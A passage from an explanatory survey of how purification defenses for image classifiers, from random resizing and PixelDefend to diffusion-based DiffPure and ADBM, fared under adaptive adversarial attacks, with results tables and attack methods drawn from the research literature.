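An attacker can backpropagate through random resizing and padding, which the second-place entry in the 2017 contest used. But the gradient changes every time the defense runs, so a step that works for one size and position may not work for the next.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues attacked their own defense by fitting each perturbation to 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding at once. They dismissed a stronger attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". But the published version allows only 12,528 patterns, and an attacker doesn't need to try them all.

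Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over the defense's random choices, r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of n draws gives a usable estimate:

∇ₓ E_r[J(D_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓJ(D_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(D_rᵢ(x), y)

Here D_r is the purifier with its random choices set to r, and the attacker draws new values of r at every step. Sangxia Huang's contest attack had already averaged gradients over random distortions, though it did so to help adversarial examples transfer to other models.

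Uesato and colleagues used one random draw per step and relied on the many steps to average out the randomness. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the defense's accuracy was 36% under the 21-pattern attack and about 1% under theirs. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at about 8/255, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

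Later work suggests that attackers may not need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that most random defenses lack enough randomness to withstand even standard attacks such as PGD. One likely reason is that PGD takes many steps, so it already averages over many random draws. Their appendix lists random cropping and rescaling among the defenses they tested. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they argued that nobody should expect random preprocessing to make a model more robust.

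*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested whether randomness makes defenses more robust. The researchers built deterministic versions of three randomized defenses, including a diffusion-based purifier, and attacked both versions of each with PGD. The deterministic versions were about as robust as the originals, so any robustness came from some other part of the design.

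The same paper reports that randomness can make a deployed system more vulnerable. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs it to fool the defense only once. If an image fools the defense 10% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Randomness does help against attackers who estimate gradients by querying the model, because random answers make those estimates unreliable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight ImageNet models under such attacks. Random resizing and padding was one of two random defenses that outperformed the other models in most cases.

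JPEG compression, a deterministic purifier, did badly in similar tests on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was at most 2.1% against three attacks that used only the model's output probabilities and up to 20,000 queries. Against attacks transferred from another model, accuracy was about 60%. Keeping a deterministic purifier's weights secret may therefore offer little protection if attackers can query the system.

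### A search inside the defense

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, assumes that adversarial images are improbable. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative network that estimates an image's probability, to search for the most probable image within a set distance of the input. The classifier then labels the result.

Backpropagating through the search means going back through every step, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by one matrix per step. If each of 50 steps shrinks the gradient by a fifth, only about one part in 70,000 is left, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. If the steps stretch the gradient instead, it explodes, which is just as unhelpful to an attacker. Song and colleagues considered an attack through the whole search impractical for this reason and because of the computation it would take.

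Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip PixelDefend's search on the backward pass. With perturbations of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that PixelDefend had claimed.

Uesato and colleagues used no gradients at all. Their attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates a gradient by running the defended model on pairs of slightly different images. Let F(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to lower, in this case the defended model's margin between the correct class and its closest rival. The attacker draws a random vector v, with a +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and a small distance c, and computes

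ĝ = v · (F(x + c·v) − F(x − c·v)) / (2c)

The attacker averages ĝ over many draws of v, moves the image a short way in the opposite direction, and projects it back into the budget.

The two-pixel example shows why this works. The score of the whole system is (x₁ + x₂)/2. If v = (1, 1), the estimate is (1, 1). If v = (1, −1), the score does not change, so the estimate is (0, 0). Reversing the signs of v gives the same two estimates, so the average over all four directions is (0.5, 0.5). This is the true gradient, which BPDA did not recover when it used the identity.

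SPSA compares images a finite distance apart, so it can also detect the effect of crossing a rounding boundary. Uesato and colleagues used it against JPEG compression on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. Accuracy with JPEG was 15% against examples made on the undefended classifier and 0% against SPSA.

PixelDefend had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack in its original paper, FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network. SPSA reduced this to about 10% at ε = 8/255. Uesato and colleagues attacked their own faster version of PixelDefend, so the figures for the original might differ slightly, but BPDA gave a very close result.

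The main drawback of SPSA is the amount of computation it needs. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free attacks as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, and each query to PixelDefend requires another search. They warn that a longer attack might find more adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a defense more robust, even if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

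PixelDefend also relied on a false assumption, that making an image more probable under a PixelCNN reliably removes an attack. Uesato and colleagues first used a PixelCNN to flag improbable images, which caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while flagging 1% of clean images. They then changed the attack to seek images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these, and the PixelCNN assigned them higher probabilities than the originals.

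Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, has a similar weakness. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, G, that turns a short list of numbers u into an image. The defense searches for the u whose image G(u) best matches the input, then classifies G(u) instead of the input.

Athalye and colleagues avoided this search by varying u directly, a method they call reparameterization. They found generated digits that closely resembled real ones but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return such a digit unchanged, so a perfect Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy. The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search was imperfect and often returned a different image. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST, so the team broke the defense only partly.

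### Secret weights

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) did not claim white-box robustness. It assumed that the attacker knew the classifier and knew that MagNet was in use, but did not have MagNet's weights. The defense uses some autoencoders as detectors, which reject images that they reconstruct poorly, and others as reformers. It picks one reformer at random and passes the remaining images through it before classification. The paper reported that MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the examples made with a strong attack on the classifier alone.

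In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would get past all 32 and produce a chosen wrong label. The altered images also worked against MagNet's autoencoders, which had not been used in the attack.

They also attacked a second purifier, APE-GAN, in the white-box setting. Like HGD, it is a differentiable network trained to clean adversarial images, and an ordinary attack on the purifier and classifier together broke it. The table shows each attack's success rate and the average ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images.

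| Purifier | Data | Success rate | Distance without purifier | Distance with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Both purifiers forced the attacker to make changes 6% to 67% larger. In that respect they did better than the 2014 autoencoders, which had made classifiers easier to fool. But APE-GAN also moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

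Carlini and Wagner recommend this kind of attack as the minimum test for any defense whose security depends on secret weights. It was never tried on HGD in the transfer studies.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that oblivious attacks, made without knowing MagNet was there, got past it if they limited the sum of all pixel changes, a measure called L1. MagNet still stopped the original ℓ2 attack from an oblivious attacker, so its apparent strength depended on which distance the tester chose.

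### Masked gradients and missing tests

Attacking HGD and APE-GAN required none of these special techniques, because their gradients were usable from the start. The HGD paper never tested an attack on the whole model. The PixelDefend and random resizing papers considered such attacks, but either tested a weak version or described a strong one as impractical.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defense is masking gradients:

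- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

These checks compare attacks on the complete defended model, so they can't reveal anything until someone runs such an attack.

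By 2020, nearly all new defenses were tested with some form of adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. For twelve, the researchers who had proposed the defense confirmed the results. Three of the thirteen changed the input much as a purifier does, and the evaluation of each had a different flaw.

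The first, a sparse Fourier transform, keeps only the strongest frequency components of an image. Its developers, like HGD's, tested it with adversarial examples generated against the classifier without the defense. Every step was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole system directly. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels in an MNIST digit, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended model.

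The second, Mixup Inference, blends the input with several other images and averages the classifier's outputs. The original evaluation included an adaptive attack, but it averaged the perturbations from several separate attacks that had each failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead backpropagated through the blending at every step. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this reduced accuracy from roughly 57% to 43.9%. The underlying classifier, trained with a form of adversarial training, scored 42.5% without Mixup Inference.

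The third, ME-Net, drops random pixels and estimates the missing values. Its developers used BPDA to get past the estimation step but did not average over the random choices. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 35% to 15%. The remaining accuracy seems to have come mostly from the classifier, which had trained on images with missing pixels. When the team attacked the classifier without the purifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

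ME-Net's random choices also sometimes made it misclassify an image it had classified correctly on another run. Adding more randomness to disrupt attacks risks more of these mistakes.

Tramèr and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defense that happens to stop a particular attack. They concluded that researchers have to design an adaptive attack by hand for each defense.

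### Denoising with adversarial training

Masked gradients can also hurt the defender, because adversarial training depends on strong attacks and a purifier without useful gradients makes those attacks weak or very slow. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net was trained with the same incomplete attack used to test it. It was 32% accurate against the improved attack, while the same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues similarly found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier.

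Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, had more success with a denoiser that left the gradients usable. Like Liao and colleagues, they had noticed that perturbations grow as they pass through a network. They placed denoising blocks inside the classifier to clean its feature maps, which record where the network has detected particular patterns. The best version replaces the features xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over the whole map:

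yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w depends on how well the features at the two positions match, and C(x) scales the total. Averaging can also remove useful information, so each block passes the result through a learned layer and adds it back to the original features.

The team trained the whole network, including the denoising blocks, on 30-step PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255. They generated new attacks throughout training, so the blocks, unlike HGD, were trained on perturbations aimed at their current weaknesses. This training required a lot of computation. Even without the blocks, a 152-layer network took about 52 hours to train on 128 graphics processors.

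The resulting network was 42.6% accurate on ImageNet after 2,000 steps of white-box PGD at ε = 16/255. The same network without denoising blocks scored 39.2%, so adversarial training provided most of the robustness. The denoising operation also contributed, since replacing it with a plain learned layer gave worse results. When Xie and colleagues trained networks with denoising blocks but without adversarial training, they tested them only on clean images, so their results do not show that denoising alone would improve robustness.

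Their white-box attacks each targeted a random wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all. The network also classified only 65.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.1% for the same design with ordinary training, a much larger loss than HGD had caused.

Dong and colleagues later tested the feature-denoising network with untargeted white-box attacks, and it did better than the seven other ImageNet models in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, two adversarially trained networks scored 48.3% and 56.8% against an iterative attack, while JPEG compression scored 3.2%. Three of HGD's six authors worked on this benchmark, but its 16 models did not include HGD. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained models were still the most robust defenses.

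## Do purifiers built on diffusion models withstand adaptive attack?

Diffusion-based purifiers only partly withstand adaptive attack, and much less well than their first tests suggested. In its original 2022 evaluation, DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, still classified about 71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a perturbation limit of 8/255. By 2026, stronger attacks had cut this to about 42% at the same limit. No published attack within that limit has brought DiffPure close to 0%, but adversarially trained classifiers are considerably more robust.

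### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, it sees clean images with different amounts of random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used ready-made diffusion models as purifiers. DiffPure handles an image in three steps:

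1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen time t* on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0, which removes the noise a little at a time.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

If x_a = x + δ is the attacked image, the first step produces

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* grows. The team used t* = 0.1 for most of its CIFAR-10 tests. Under the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so each pixel value is multiplied by about 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so that standard deviation is about 41 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 on the same scale.

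The reverse process relies on the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. With s(x, t) as the network's estimate of the score, β(t) as the noise rate at time t, and h as the step size, each step is

x ← x + ½β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] · h + √(β(t) · h) · n

Every step draws fresh noise n. The team set h to 0.001, so going back from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps, and each step runs a large U-Net.

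HGD learned from attacked images and the classifier's outputs. DiffPure uses neither, so it is not tuned to one kind of attack, and a defender can put it in front of any classifier without training anything. PixelDefend also moved images toward more probable ones, but unlike DiffPure, it did not first cover the perturbation with noise.

### How much noise to add

The case for the noise rests on a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise has been added up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues proved that

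d/dt D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. As it falls with added noise, clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart. If they are close enough by t*, a reverse process trained on clean images should treat both alike.

The theorem does not say how close they are by t*. For a single picture, a short calculation suggests that they may still be far apart. The noisy versions of x and x_a form two clouds of equal spread, and the distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is

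√α · ‖δ‖ / √(1 − α)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attack shifts each of them by the full 8/255, the distance at t* = 0.1 is about 10, so the clouds hardly overlap. The noise is five times as large as the perturbation in any one pixel, but it is random while the perturbation follows a fixed pattern, so the noise hides the pattern without destroying it. This calculation does not contradict the theorem, because the distributions of all images overlap more than these two clouds do, but it shows that noise alone cannot be relied on to erase an attack.

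Adding more noise has a price, because it also wipes out the content of the picture. A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean one:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*, so the last two terms favor a small t*. But the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the size of the original perturbation. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the bound therefore cannot guarantee that purification removes the perturbation.

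The best t* depends on the strength of the attack and has to be found by experiment. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy at 8/255 peaked at t* = 0.075 and then declined. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy was still rising at 0.15. Increasing t* from 0.1 to 0.15 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. A defender who tuned t* against the weaker attack would have added too little noise.

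### The first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images with AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that adjusts its own step sizes, and averaged gradients over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, using a ResNet-50, DiffPure reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

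DiffPure's lead was larger for attacks that the competing defenses had not been trained on. A network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0% against those attacks, 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks, and 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks.

The team also tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples built on the bare classifier, the kind of test that had misled HGD's makers. These examples had no effect. DiffPure classified 89.6% of them correctly, compared with 89.0% of clean images. The team's headline figures came instead from attacks on the purifier and classifier together, and the weakness of those attacks was in how they computed gradients.

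### Why the gradients were wrong

To backpropagate through a network, software normally stores every intermediate result. DiffPure runs a U-Net with tens of layers 100 times in a row, which amounts to thousands of layers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that at most 20 of these steps fit into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. Such a long chain can also make gradients vanish or explode, and the fresh noise in each step makes them vary from run to run.

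Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to deal with the memory problem. It solves a second equation that retraces the image's path through the purifier from the end, updating the gradient along the way, so the path doesn't have to be stored. The method needs the same amount of memory however many steps there are.

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient only if the steps are infinitely small. With finite steps, the retraced path drifts from the original, and the gradient is then computed at images that the purifier never produced. The team had checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank with the step size. They had also found that steps one-tenth as long hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. Neither check compared the adjoint gradient with the true one for the actual purifier.

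In a third check, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, left DiffPure with 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the 70.6% under AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence against gradient masking, since a gradient-free attack often beats a gradient attack when gradients are masked. But randomness in a defense also weakens Square Attack, so its lower success rate did not show that the gradients were good.

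### A shorter path for the attacker

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they called a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker backpropagates through a few-step version of the purifier that fits in memory and uses the resulting images against the full version. The gradients are exact for the few-step version but only approximate those of the full purifier.

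DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 74.4% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.8% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Both tests used the same defense and attack algorithm, so the difference of more than 27 points came from the gradients.

PGD was also much stronger than AutoAttack, under which DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap even with exact gradients, and suggest that a defense's randomness disrupts how AutoAttack adjusts its step size. This may not fully explain the gap, because a later evaluation found AutoAttack's main gradient method almost as strong as PGD.

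Many developers of purifiers had used BPDA, which skips the purifier on the backward pass, and regarded it as the strongest attack available. But BPDA is a poor measure of how robust diffusion purifiers are. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 81.5%. BPDA results also did not show which designs were better, as Lee and Kim found when they tested a purifier called GDMP. GDMP guides the reverse process by pulling the purified image back toward the input to preserve its content. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255.

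| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Toward similar pixel values | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Toward similar visual structure | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Under BPDA, guidance seems to improve accuracy on clean images with almost no loss of robustness. Under the stronger attack, guidance greatly reduces robustness, most likely because the input that guides purification also contains the adversarial perturbation.

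Lee and Kim found similar errors in two purifiers that do not use diffusion. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values directly, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to 0% when the attack used its real gradients. SODEF, to which the adjoint method also applies, scored 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with exact ones. Its underlying classifier scored 53.7% alone, so adding SODEF lowered the score but appeared to raise it when the attack used adjoint gradients.

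### A loss at every step

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, tried to keep the gradient from fading over the long chain. An ordinary attack measures its loss only at the end, after the classifier. DiffAttack adds a second loss along the way:

L = L_class + λ · average over t of [w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

Here xₜ is the image at time t while DiffPure is adding noise, x′ₜ is the image at the same time while it is removing noise, d measures the distance between them, w(t) is a weight, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker increases the distance to push the reverse process off course. Some of these intermediate images are only a few computation steps from the input, so their gradients pass back through fewer steps.

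DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and to 28.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. It also reduced the accuracy of a second type of diffusion purifier to 54.7%, compared with 75.0% under BPDA.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) dispute how strong DiffAttack was. They report that it still used the adjoint method against DiffPure. They ran its code, saved the images it produced, and gave them to DiffPure again. DiffPure classified 55.5% of them correctly with one purification per image, and 61.6% when it averaged over 50 purifications.

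The drop in success is related to how the tester counts successes. A randomized defense sometimes misclassifies an image by chance. If the tester records a success as soon as any attack step causes an error, many of the recorded images will fail to fool the defense on most later attempts. Du and colleagues therefore test the saved images separately. Their method is right for a system that an attacker can try only once, but one chance success may be enough for an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image.

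### Exact gradients

Checkpointing gives the true gradient without storing the whole computation:

1. Run the purifier forward, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Go to the last step, rerun it from the saved image and noise, and backpropagate through it.
3. Discard that step's internal results and do the same for the step before, carrying the gradient along.

Memory use stays at roughly that of a single step, but every step must run twice. Kang and colleagues had described a similar procedure. Du and colleagues checked that their gradients matched those of ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

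In 2024, Li and colleagues used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 random draws per step, and reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Doubling either the number of steps or the number of draws made no real difference, which suggests that this attack had nearly reached its limit. An earlier attack that also used checkpointing had reduced accuracy only to 53.5%, which Li and colleagues attributed to too few steps or draws.

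The next table shows how DiffPure's reported accuracy changed. All figures are percentages for one purification per image, and every attack averaged gradients over 20 draws. The two CIFAR-10 columns are for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a larger WideResNet-70-16, and the ImageNet column is for a ResNet-50.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradients | CIFAR-10, 8/255, smaller | CIFAR-10, 8/255, larger | ImageNet, 4/255 |
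|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.6 | 71.3 | 40.9 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, surrogate | 46.8 | 51.1 | 38.7 |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | DiffAttack | 46.9 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, exact | – | 45.8 | – |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, exact | 43.5 | – | 24.0 |

Differences of a few points within a column mean little, because each group drew its own sample of images. The standard error is roughly two points for samples of about 500 images, and about four points for the 100 ImageNet images that Du and colleagues used. The drop after 2022 is too large for sampling error to explain.

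When Du and colleagues averaged 50 DiffPure purifications per image, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.8% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, to 41.8%. Averaging makes the majority outcome more reliable, so it helps with clean images, which DiffPure usually gets right, but not with attacked images, which it usually gets wrong.

Even so, DiffPure did better than HGD. Athalye and Carlini reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet at 4/255. DiffPure kept 24% at the same budget, though with a different classifier, against an attack that used its exact gradients. Randomness in the reverse process seems to contribute little to this robustness. In 2022, switching to a reverse process without fresh noise reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%, and Nie and colleagues concluded that randomness was protecting it. But when Li and colleagues made a similar switch and attacked with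 exact gradients, accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 41.2%, so most of the apparent benefit of randomness had come from the trouble it caused the original attack.

In tests by Du and colleagues on the same hardware, the exact-gradient attack took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint attack it replaced. The surrogate attack took about 4 minutes, but DiffPure kept 50.4% accuracy under it, compared with 43.5% under exact gradients on the same images.

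That gap matters for newer purifiers tested with surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim proposed one that purifies each image eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 42.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 39.1%. Both of the purifier's scores would probably fall under an attack that uses exact gradients, and its 3.1-point lead on ImageNet could disappear.

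### When exact gradients are not enough

Du and colleagues also attacked an energy-based purifier. This kind of defense uses a network U that gives natural-looking images a low value, called energy, and moves the input downhill while adding noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · nₖ

The purifier repeats this step 1,500 times, with η controlling the step size. Hill, who co-wrote the 2026 evaluation, had helped design the defense and had reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under BPDA.

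An attacker who backpropagates through one step needs its derivative:

I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(xₖ)

The second term depends on how the slope of U changes. The original network consists of straight-line pieces, so its slope changes only at the joints. The second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the derivative of the whole step is the identity matrix I, which BPDA also uses as its approximation. For this purifier, exact gradients and BPDA are equivalent, and the attacker learns nothing from either about how the purifier will respond.

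Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new version of U with smooth curves in place of the joints. The smooth version scored 49.8% under BPDA, close to the original's result, and 6.1% under PGD with exact gradients. The original purifier probably has the same weakness, since the two versions score so similarly under BPDA, but the experiment does not prove it. A direct test would be to try the images that fooled the smooth version on the original. Du and colleagues leave networks with sharp joints to future work.

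The same evaluation shows how much a diffusion purifier depends on its training images. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on other datasets. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images gave 37.9% robust accuracy, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, while a model trained on food photographs gave 7.7%. A defender can therefore avoid training a purifier only if a diffusion model trained on similar images already exists.

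### Attacks outside the pixel budget

The attacks described so far kept every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues, includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes across the image and limits them with a measure of how different two images look to a viewer. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a simpler purifier that removes the noise in one step.

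Coarse changes are well suited to attacking DiffPure because the noise it adds is independent from pixel to pixel. The noise in a single pixel has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0–255 scale, but averaging over an 8-by-8 block reduces this to about 5, so a shift shared by the whole block remains detectable. The altered image also still resembles a natural one, so the reverse process is unlikely to correct it.

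The 0.0% is not directly comparable to the 42% from the exact-gradient attacks, because DiffBreak may change some pixels by more than 8/255. It still weakens one of DiffPure's main claims, that it resists unforeseen kinds of attack. *TARO* reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust under the same attack and against examples transferred from DiffPure. Those results come from the purifier's developers, and DiffPure's developers had also tested their defense with an attack they believed was strong.

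### Training a diffusion model to purify

DiffPure uses diffusion models that learned only to generate pictures. Li and colleagues retrained one specifically for purification and called the result ADBM, for adversarial diffusion bridge model. In ordinary training, the network sees a clean image mixed with random noise n and learns to predict n. In ADBM's training, the mixture also contains an adversarial perturbation δ, and the network learns to predict

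n + c(t) · δ

The factor c(t) shrinks to zero as t approaches 0, so the reverse process should remove the perturbation gradually along with the noise.

To create each perturbation, the team ran three steps of PGD against the current denoiser and the classifier together, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. HGD's training also used a fixed classifier and attacked images, but its developers generated all the attacks in advance. ADBM's training generates new attacks as the denoiser changes, as adversarial training does. Including the classifier in the attack raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.0% to 47.7%.

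Li and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained ADBM would restore every clean image exactly. The proof assumes that the training loss is small for the perturbation applied to the image. An adaptive attacker looks for perturbations on which the loss is large, so the theorem does not guarantee that ADBM withstands adaptive attack.

The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and the strongest adversarially trained network in the study. All three used the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10, and the purifiers took five reverse steps. Li and colleagues used the strongest attack they knew against each defense, which was PGD with exact gradients for the purifiers and AutoAttack for the adversarially trained network.

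| Defense | Clean images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |

ADBM scored 2.5 to 5.5 points higher than DiffPure. The adversarially trained network beat ADBM by 23 points against ℓ∞ attacks, the kind it had been trained on, and was slightly more accurate on clean images. It did far worse than either purifier against the two kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network scored 50.3% and ADBM 25.2%, but ADBM scored higher against the other two attacks.

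Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for a defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks. The purifiers do better against other attacks within the budgets in the table, although DiffBreak's result suggests that this advantage does not extend to every new kind of attack.

Several other attempts to improve on DiffPure failed under the exact attack. Li and colleagues tested three variants at 8/255. Two were much worse than plain DiffPure, at 22.1% and 13.3%, and the third was about equal to it, at 43.8%.

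Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't solve the problem either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but their attack used adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with a purifier that took only five reverse steps, few enough to backpropagate through directly. Adding the purifier lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%. The purifier probably changed the images in ways the network had not been trained on, which hurt accuracy more than removing the adversarial perturbation helped.

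### Attackers without access, and the cost of purifying

Diffusion purifiers look much stronger under black-box attacks. Li and colleagues tested three query-only attacks, two of which used up to 5,000 search steps, and one transfer attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none reduced the accuracy of DiffPure or ADBM below 90%, while the best adversarially trained network fell to 76.3% under one of the query attacks. Randomness probably accounts for much of the purifiers' advantage, as it did for earlier random defenses.

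The transfer attack was a weak test because it used examples built on the classifier alone. A determined attacker would build them on a purifier and classifier together. That would be easier against DiffPure than against HGD's secret denoisers, since Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that anyone can download. An attacker who guesses which model a company uses has the purifier's exact weights and needs only a stand-in for the classifier.

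Some attacks succeed without access to the defended model when the size of their pixel changes isn't limited. Natural Color Fool, which changes an image's colors, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 77.3% to 30.1%, and ADBM's from 79.5% to 33.9%. Nie and colleagues had warned in 2022 that diffusion models are sensitive to color and that DiffPure could not defend against color changes.

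The original DiffPure was also too slow for most uses. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, it took 10.6 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image, 190 times as long as the classifier alone. An ImageNet image took 17.1 seconds at the noise setting the team used for that dataset.

Most of that time added little robustness. Li and colleagues used a reverse process that adds no fresh noise and can take much larger steps. With it, DiffPure scored 41.2% at 8/255 with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, while ADBM scored 47.7% with five steps and 45.7% with one. On a newer processor, the NVIDIA 3090, purifying and classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 4.4 seconds with 100 steps, a quarter of a second with five, and 0.06 seconds with one. The long chain mainly made DiffPure slow to run and hard to test. Li and colleagues report that with five steps, an attack with exact gradients takes about as much computation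 as a standard AutoAttack run.

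## Can a denoiser come with a proof of robustness?

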